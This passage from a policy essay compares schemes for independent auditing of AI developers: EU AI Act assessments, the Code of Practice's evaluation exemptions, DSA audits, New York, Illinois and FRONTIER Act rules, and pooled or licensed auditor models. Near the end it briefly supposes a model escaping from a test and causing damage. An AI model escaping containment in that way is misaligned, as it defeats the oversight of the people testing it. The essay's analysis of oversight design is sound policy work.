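A shortage of notified bodies was one reason for the extension. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it cited delays in designating both conformity assessment bodies and the national authorities responsible for the Act. The final law also mentions late standards, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as a major challenge that helped drive the extension. Late standards were probably the bigger problem for Annex III systems, since most of them will never need a notified body.

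A shortage of notified bodies has mixed effects for the developers that do need one. A body with a long waiting list loses little if a dissatisfied client leaves, so it is freer to be strict. But it may also rush its work, and governments under pressure to reduce the backlog may approve weaker assessors.

The Omnibus is meant to increase the supply of bodies that can assess AI. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them under their existing approval, if the authorities have checked their independence and knowledge of AI. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also introduces codes for the kinds of AI that a body may assess, with one for generative AI and another for emerging technologies such as agents. This should make it harder for a body that understands only image recognition to approve a chatbot.

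The Commission had wanted the rules to start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates instead. Fixed dates create better incentives, because companies help write technical standards and, under the Commission's plan, could have postponed their own obligations by working slowly.

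The delay also gives developers a reason to release systems before the deadline, because those systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that sells the first copy of its recruitment software on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without any assessment, while a competitor that launches two days later must complete one. The exemption also discourages developers from making improvements that would count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

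Parliament and the Council also changed two of the assessment routes. Machinery no longer follows the AI Act's ordinary procedure. Instead, the Commission will add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, is now responsible for any outside assessment required for two kinds of system: high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

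Under this arrangement, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The developer pays the notified body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the assignment immediately if the work is inadequate. A notified body that wants more of these assignments has to satisfy the Commission, not the developer. This resembles one part of the Gujarat package, which stopped plants from choosing their auditors.

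The new route will probably apply to very few systems. It excludes AI in regulated products, and most uses in Annex III don't need an outside assessor. The most likely candidates are biometric systems made by companies that also train their own general-purpose models.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Frontier models such as Claude and Gemini come under separate rules. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, by the certification company Nemko, describes these duties in more detail. None of these duties requires an outside evaluator or the approval of a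 notified body.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, goes further. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with Article 55, or they can refuse and show compliance by other means. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

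Under Appendix 3.5 of the code, signatories should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators should receive the access, information and time that the developer's own testers need. That includes, where appropriate, the model's chain of thought and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, far longer than evaluators have sometimes had. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission.

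The developer still chooses the evaluator. The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free from its control when drawing conclusions. A strict reading would exclude a firm that earns much of its income from the developer, and might even exclude a non-profit that relies on the developer for free use of its models, while a loose reading would admit almost anyone who is not a subsidiary. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, but the definition sets no limit on fees or repeated contracts.

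### The "similarly safe" exemption

A developer needs no outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference can be a model that went on the market before the code appeared, or one that has since gone through the code's full risk assessment. To qualify, the new model must not raise any materially different danger. It must also score no higher than the reference on simple tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or minor differences. Finally, the developer must not know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk.

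This exemption makes sense when a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that evaluators have already examined, because evaluators are in short supply and a second full evaluation may waste their time. Developers usually release a new flagship model because it is more capable than the last, so it should rarely qualify.

The exemption from outside evaluation is weak because the developer makes the comparison itself. A company that wants the exemption has reason to choose easy tests, make little effort to bring out the new model's abilities, and avoid looking for differences it would rather not find. To counter this, the code requires up-to-date tests and a wide safety margin where the developer is uncertain. The developer must also justify the exemption to the AI Office, which could then challenge a poor comparison.

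Small increases could also add up. Suppose each new model scores 3 per cent higher than its reference, the developer treats the increase as minor, and the new model then becomes the reference for the next. After five releases, the latest model would score 16 per cent higher than the only one that outsiders had tested. The code is unclear on whether an exempted model can serve as a reference. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring every reference model to have had its own outside evaluation.

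### The exemption for failed searches

The code also excuses developers that "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators" after looking for them early enough. It suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no qualified evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model.

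Some exemption like this is hard to avoid while so few people can test frontier models. Without it, a developer might have to delay a release because METR and the other evaluators were busy, and an evaluator that knew it was indispensable could charge very high fees.

But the exemption rewards a developer for an unsuccessful search. A developer could offer a low fee, demand a veto over the report or allow only a few days for testing, and then truthfully report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. It also has less reason to help train new evaluators, because it benefits from the shortage. The requirement to search early helps a little. A call open for 20 working days followed by 20 working days of testing takes eight weeks, so a developer that starts looking a month before release has probably not left enough time. Officials could judge the search much better if they also saw the terms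 the developer offered and the replies it received.

### The Commission's power to test models itself

The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model through its AI Office instead of relying on evaluators the developer chooses. Article 92, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when the information the Office has requested is not enough. It also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientists. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and can fine a developer that denies them access.

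The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which Altman pledged to outside evaluators in September. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would reveal its tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law.

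The Commission selects the experts, through a public call or from its scientific panel, and the EU pays them. The Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they share owners, managers or staff with one. Past contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. Disqualifying everyone with such contracts would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, because they gained that knowledge by working with developers. Developers may object to an expert only if they give reasons why the expert is not independent or not qualified.

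This arrangement removes most of the incentive problems that affect invited evaluators, because the developer does not select the experts, pay them or decide whether they return. The experts could still be lenient if they hoped for a job at an AI company later, which the rules about past contracts do not address. The Commission may also have its own reasons not to test a company's models, for example if it wants the company to invest in Europe.

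The larger weakness is that the Commission may never use its power to evaluate models, because Article 92 sets no timetable and does not require an evaluation before release. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it is unclear how far the Commission could examine a model that a company uses only in-house.

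Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. By early December the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92, but this was only four months after enforcement began, and for checks on compliance the Act requires officials to ask for information first.

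Staffing may be a more lasting obstacle. The code's drafters recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, comparable to the UK institute's technical staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the organisation Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but they advise the AI Office and do not replace its permanent staff. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for another workshop, the AI Office also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

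### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU already requires regular outside audits in a different industry. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to be audited every year, at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer questions, and publish the report with confidential passages removed.

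The platform chooses its auditor, within limits that address several of the problems at Enron and the rating agencies:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same platform for more than 10 years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The ban on fees that depend on the result is probably the most valuable of these rules, because it removes the most direct way to buy a favourable report. The ten-year limit on keeping a client is long, but a shorter one might not help much, since compulsory changes of audit firm have had weak results in accounting.

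| Outside check | Is it compulsory? | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body, ordinary route | For some biometric systems and regulated products | Developer | Developer |
| Notified body acting for the Commission | For the few systems under the AI Office that need an outside assessment | Commission | Developer |
| External evaluation under the Code of Practice | No, and signatories have two exemptions | Developer | Not fixed by the code |
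| Evaluation under Article 92 | Only if the Commission decides to carry one out | Commission | Commission |
| DSA audit | Every year | Platform | Platform |

DSA audits will also cover AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. The Omnibus makes the DSA risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for examining these systems. The AI Office can still investigate them under the AI Act afterwards.

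Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, most of them by large accounting firms. Many of the reports identified duties that the platform had failed to meet, so auditors were willing to criticise clients who were paying them. It probably helped that the audits were compulsory and the fees did not depend on the verdict. A platform also loses less from a critical report when its competitors receive them too. Auditors gave no conclusion on some duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers had no independent opinion on some of the most disputed questions. The DSA does not require backchecks, and without them nobody can tell how many failures the auditors missed.

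## What do US audit laws and pledges say about the auditor's independence?

US lawmakers have begun to require outside audits of AI, but they mostly let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. New York City was first, with a law on hiring software. Illinois has since passed a law on frontier models, and a bill in Congress would go further.

### New York City: independent auditors, few audits

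New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

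The city's rules on independence are fairly strict. The auditor must not have helped make, sell or use the software, must not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and must not have a financial interest in either. These rules prevent firms from auditing their own work, but the employer or the vendor still picks the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found published audit reports for only 18, or fewer than 5 per cent. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because it covers software only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does.

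Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law did not apply to it and published nothing. The law does not require employers to stop using software that gets a bad result, so their main risk is having to publish it.

The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of illegal use counts separately, so a year of it could cost an employer about $546,000. Employers had little reason to expect such a fine. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

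Independence rules cannot help if companies can avoid audits entirely. The newer measures for frontier developers reduce this problem by setting numerical thresholds for who needs an audit, which leaves less to the company's judgement.

### Illinois: an audit against the company's own promises

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

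Illinois' audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A well-funded laboratory with no sales will therefore not need an audit, however capable its models are. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

The developer hires the auditor, which must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer can therefore no longer hide an audit with an embarrassing result, though it can still replace a strict auditor the following year.

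The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so the audit cannot show that the framework is adequate. It may also reward vague frameworks. Suppose one developer promises outside evaluators 20 working days with each new model but gives them 18, while a second promises "appropriate" outside testing and allows three days. The auditor would have to report that the first developer broke its promise, but might find nothing wrong with the second. After a few such audits, the first developer's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less.

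The audit is still useful where a framework is specific. The framework must cover third-party evaluations, cybersecurity and the risks of models the company uses in-house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. If a developer promises evaluators a particular level of access, the auditor can check whether they got it. Evaluators such as METR currently have to rely on the developer's goodwill or a private contract for that access.

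Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so victims cannot sue under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. A developer that takes the audit seriously will probably do so because it fears bad publicity more than the fine.

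### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925, would create two kinds of national audit. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, although members can reintroduce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI safety.

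The first kind is a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. Each would hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework.

The bill lets the developer pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

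The last rule stops a developer from paying a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still replace an auditor that fails it. An auditor could earn $1 million this year whatever it concludes, yet expect another $1 million next year only if it passes the developer. The bill does not set a minimum contract term or require the developer to explain why it changed auditors.

The ban on financial interests clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. But the bill does not define a financial interest, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a large consulting contract or free use of the developer's models counts. The ban also does not cover shareholders that the auditor and the developer have in common. Google, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and Hugging Face, which may soon become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

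The bill does not expressly stop a firm from helping to design a developer's safety controls and then auditing them. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted" practices, which in accounting would forbid this, but AI auditing has few such practices so far. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is stricter, since it would bar evaluators that have any other significant business with the developer.

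The bill would give auditors much stronger access rights than most current contracts do. The auditor would have a right of access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. A developer therefore could not respond to a harsh report by giving the next year's auditor less access.

However, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets but make the audit hard to check. An auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. Someone repeating part of the audit later might not be able to find out which records the auditor had read.

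The report must name the people who worked on the audit, describe their conflicts of interest and explain their methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. Personal signatures address a problem seen in the Enron case, where the partner in charge had far more at stake with that one client than his firm, Arthur Andersen, did. A lead auditor who signs a bad report risks their own reputation as well as the firm's.

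Developers would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. They could remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they would have to justify each kind of redaction and send the government an unredacted copy. Officials could then notice if a developer had hidden criticism by calling it a trade secret.

A developer that breaks these rules could pay up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. The penalties in this part of the bill apply only to developers, so an auditor that files a careless report would risk its reputation and perhaps an ordinary lawsuit, but not a fine under the Act.

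### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The second kind of audit would apply to developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Besides undergoing the compliance audit, they would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer kept its promises. Its assessment would include models the developer uses only in-house.

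An IVO would report at least every six months and would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore could not delay a finished report or negotiate its wording before officials saw it. This matters because developers can influence what evaluators write. METR, for example, changed the emphasis and tone of its public report on its investigation at OpenAI after the company commented on a draft. But the bill does not forbid an IVO from showing the developer an early draft, so some negotiation could continue in private.

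The report would also have to describe any material limit on the IVO's scope, access or information, so officials would learn if a developer withheld records. Withholding necessary records would itself be a violation.

If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to say so. This addresses Brundage and colleagues' concern that an accurate audit can quickly become misleading. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

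The bill's strongest incentive is that the government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it. This gives an IVO a good reason to report problems in writing, even if that angers the client.

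It may also lead IVOs to warn about everything. An IVO that lists 200 possible problems is less likely to lose its licence than one that picks out the five that matter, but its report is much less useful. Credit rating agencies became more pessimistic but no more accurate when Congress made them easier to sue, and IVOs might do the same. The requirement that recommended repairs be adequate helps a little, because a long list of vague warnings would not meet it.

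Officials may also hesitate to use such a severe penalty. If only three IVOs have licences and one verifies several developers, revoking its licence would leave those developers without a verifier. A fine or a temporary ban on new clients would be easier to impose.

The standard that IVOs would apply is loose, which makes their mistakes hard to prove. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the IVO believes that the model will bring $100 billion in benefits, it could call the safeguards acceptable. A lenient IVO could therefore approve the model without hiding any dangers, by accepting the developer's optimistic forecast of the benefits. An honest IVO could gradually come to share that forecast without noticing.

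The bill is also less specific about payment for IVOs than for compliance auditors, as the section on IVOs does not repeat the ban on pay that depends on results. Instead, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report where their money comes from. An IVO would have to show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence. Hardly any firm paid by developers could qualify if that meant having little income from AI companies, but most could if it meant only having no owners or directors from the industry.

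The developer would still choose its IVO from the licensed ones. Unless the Under Secretary's rules prevented it, a developer that disliked a report could hire a different IVO. The licence would set a minimum quality, but IVOs that met it could still compete to be the least demanding.

One clause would allow something close to the backchecks in Gujarat. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and IVOs would have to keep their supporting material for at least five years. Unlike the Gujarat scheme, the bill does not require a different IVO to do these repeats or set a minimum rate for them, so an Under Secretary who wanted to avoid conflict with developers could order none.

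The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are, which would give Congress some warning of such problems. The first assessments could easily come 18 months or more after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules and would then have to license the first IVO, and existing developers would have a year after that to hire one.

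The FRONTIER Act would also replace state audit laws. One clause would bar states from imposing their own obligations on audits of catastrophic risk, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Illinois would lose little, since the federal compliance audit is so similar to its own. The bigger drawback is that no state could test requirements that might work better, such as random assignment of auditors.

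### Who is protected from lawsuits?

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, so a company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO. Those who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that followed the Act and the government's rules would be protected even from these lawsuits.

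This immunity weakens the financial incentive to be strict. Suppose an IVO would lose $10 million by failing a client. If it were lenient and outsiders found out, it would lose a licence worth $30 million and pay $70 million in damages. Leniency would then be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below 10 per cent. With immunity from damages, that threshold would rise to 33 per cent.

Without immunity, a small non-profit might refuse the work, because it could not pay for a catastrophe and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. The threat of damages far beyond its means would also do little to make it more careful. But a large accounting firm could pay substantial damages and would have good reason to avoid them. A cap on damages that rose with the IVO's size would keep small evaluators in the market while protecting large firms less than immunity does.

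California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, failed. The original version would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could have used its certificate as a defence if somebody sued over an injury or property damage.

That defence would have made a lenient certificate valuable even if nobody trusted it. If a certificate saved a developer an expected $30 million in damages, the developer would have reason to pay for one from whichever approved organisation was easiest to satisfy. Supporters could answer that certification was voluntary and developers needed a reason to take part. But a smaller reward, such as faster government purchasing, would have harmed victims less. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system could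 "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Connecticut has chosen to try IVOs in a pilot programme, which is a good opportunity to measure whether they are accurate. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to measure this. The state could have two IVOs assess the same system without seeing each other's work and then compare their findings. If it only records how many companies took part and whether they were satisfied, it will learn little, because companies may be most satisfied with a lenient IVO.

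### The White House accord

Six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

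The accord is voluntary. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but that the government announced no way to enforce it. Desai complains that it does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm it already pays millions.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another certification firm, makes a similar complaint in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but Sullivan's point is correct. If a proper audit costs $2 million, a superficial one costs $200,000, and both satisfy the accord, the careful auditor has to rely on clients wanting more than the minimum.

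Having auditors report to independent directors should help somewhat, because the managers who run the safety controls then cannot keep a bad report to themselves. But those directors may not be the ones who choose the auditor. Even where they formally are, as in American financial audits, managers can have most of the influence over the choice.

According to Stan, the companies promised to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. They did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

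This order creates an easily avoidable conflict of interest. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may ask those auditors to help write them. The auditors would then be judging controls they had helped design. It would have been better to finish the standards first, or to bar anyone who works on them from the audit.

Some appointments came before the December deadlines. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI made its agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations in November. The accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator, so these arrangements may well satisfy it.

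Whether Accenture counts as independent of Anthropic depends on the definition. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 of its staff. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. With annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture can easily meet the financial part. It would probably fail the AI Evaluator Forum's test, because the partnership looks like significant other business with Anthropic. Accenture may still do honest work, but it has a reason to want customers to trust Claude.

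Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic has at least published criteria that outsiders can compare with its choices, something the accord did not require.

### The terms side by side

The table compares the measures that set terms for auditors. In every column, the audited company or its supplier chooses the auditor.

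| | Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Employer or software vendor | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer |
| Payment | Employer or vendor | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | Left to regulations | No terms |
| Conflicts of interest | No part in making, selling or using the software; no job or financial interest with employer or vendor | No financial interest in the developer | No financial interest in either direction | Independence from the AI industry; details left to regulations | "Independent", without a definition |
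| Access | No special right | Requirements set by the statute | Everything reasonably necessary, with possible limits on notes and copies | Everything reasonably necessary; the report must describe any material limits | No terms |
| Scope | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Developer's own framework | Developer's own framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Whether safeguards are adequate, including for in-house use | Whether internal controls work |
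| Publication | Summary | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report; full report goes straight to the government | Reports go to a board committee |
| Penalties | $500 to $1,500 per violation, counted daily | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million a day for the developer | Up to $1 million a day for the developer; loss of licence for the IVO | None |

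## Who else could choose and pay the auditor?

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and the whole AI industry through a levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they do not recommend any payment model yet because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work and it is unclear which would suit frontier AI. Two of the co-authors, Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, have proposed rival systems, so agreement may have been difficult.

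An auditor has more reason to be accurate if it, or whoever hired it, loses something when it approves a dangerous model. The last column of the table shows who, apart from the victims, would lose something.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who loses by a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | AI companies, through a levy | The auditor, if the fund stops giving it work |
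| Licensed competing verifiers | Developer, from a government list | Developer | The verifier, which may lose its licence |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premiums | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |
| Government evaluators | Government, which does the work itself | Taxpayers or a levy | Officials, mostly in reputation |
| Inspector of auditors | Same as before | Same as before, plus funding for the inspector | The auditor, through fines or loss of accreditation |

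### A pooled fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest companies, that would be $10 million to $50 million a year, roughly what a big listed American company pays for its financial audit.

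Whether this is enough depends on how many people a good audit needs. If six developers each needed 30 full-time auditors, and each auditor cost $460,000 a year, as in AVERI's budget, the audits would cost about $83 million a year. Paying other teams to repeat a fifth of the work would add $17 million, bringing the total to about $100 million. If the six companies each spent $50 billion a year, a levy of 0.033 per cent on that spending would cover the cost.

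At the proposed 0.05 per cent, the fund would collect $150 million, enough to pay about 325 people. That may be as many specialists as worked on frontier safety at all non-profits and government institutes in early 2026, so the fund would probably run out of qualified people to hire before it ran out of money.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy. A developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending of its own, so it would pay much less than a rival that builds data centres. A levy on all spending to buy or rent computing power would be harder to avoid.

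An assessor paid by the fund would have little to gain from pleasing the developer. To discourage careless work, the fund could give more assignments to assessors whose findings hold up in backchecks.

Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. They worry about conflicts of interest beyond fees, because many people with the right skills used to work for AI companies and may own shares that they cannot yet sell.

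It would be better for the fund to draw assessors at random from a list of specialists in each risk, because a draw from all assessors could send a biologist to examine a developer's computer security. If only one organisation can test for a particular risk, the fund would assign it without a draw, and the developer still could not replace it with a weaker one.

The main danger is that the companies end up controlling the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the first contributors together and provide the first money, and an independent non-profit to run the fund. They cite the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of more than $10 million that the Forum's members and several philanthropists have supported since 2023. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum has managed the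 money itself since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

The research fund lost its independence without anyone plotting against it. If the same thing happened to an audit fund, the developers' association would choose their auditors. Each contributor to a voluntary fund also has some power over it. If six companies pay equal shares and one leaves in protest at a harsh report, the fund loses 17 per cent of its income.

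A compulsory levy would largely solve this problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a fund administrator with its own governance and explicit authority to collect and spend companies' money. The companies would have no say in who evaluated them. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and an independent auditor would check the fund's accounts every year and publish the results.

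The paper's model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies have paid fees towards its reviews since 1992, but the FDA decides whether a drug is safe. Even compulsory fees leave the industry some influence, because Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates review deadlines with drug companies. An audit fund would be more secure if its levy did not expire.

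### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would let developers keep choosing and paying their auditor, but they would have to choose from private regulators that the government has licensed. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer that would have to buy these services. They first published the idea in 2019, and it inspired many later proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

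In their system, the government decides what result it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to achieve it, and must show that their methods work in order to get and keep a licence. Every company in the industry has to hire one of these regulators, but can switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. Licensing is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient, because a lenient one would miss the government's target and lose its licence.

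Hadfield and Clark want a market mainly because it would attract investment in the new technology they think regulating AI will require, such as software that monitors a company's models automatically. They think governments are bad at inventing such technology. Officials would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that won clients by cheating.

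Judging regulators by their results works best when failures are common enough to count. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one each oversee five developers. The strict regulator's developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the lenient one's have a 1 per cent chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 98 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 78 per cent chance, so the government could not reliably tell them apart by their results.

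For rare disasters, officials therefore have to judge the regulators' methods. In Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons, an expert group decides whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model does not make such weapons easier for terrorists to produce. This is sensible, but it requires experts who can recognise a weak test.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm from other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer could still be sued if one of its models escaped from a test and did damage. Ball compares AI to electricity, since nobody sues the power company when a criminal uses a computer.

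Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the government revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, all of its clients would lose their legal protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations.

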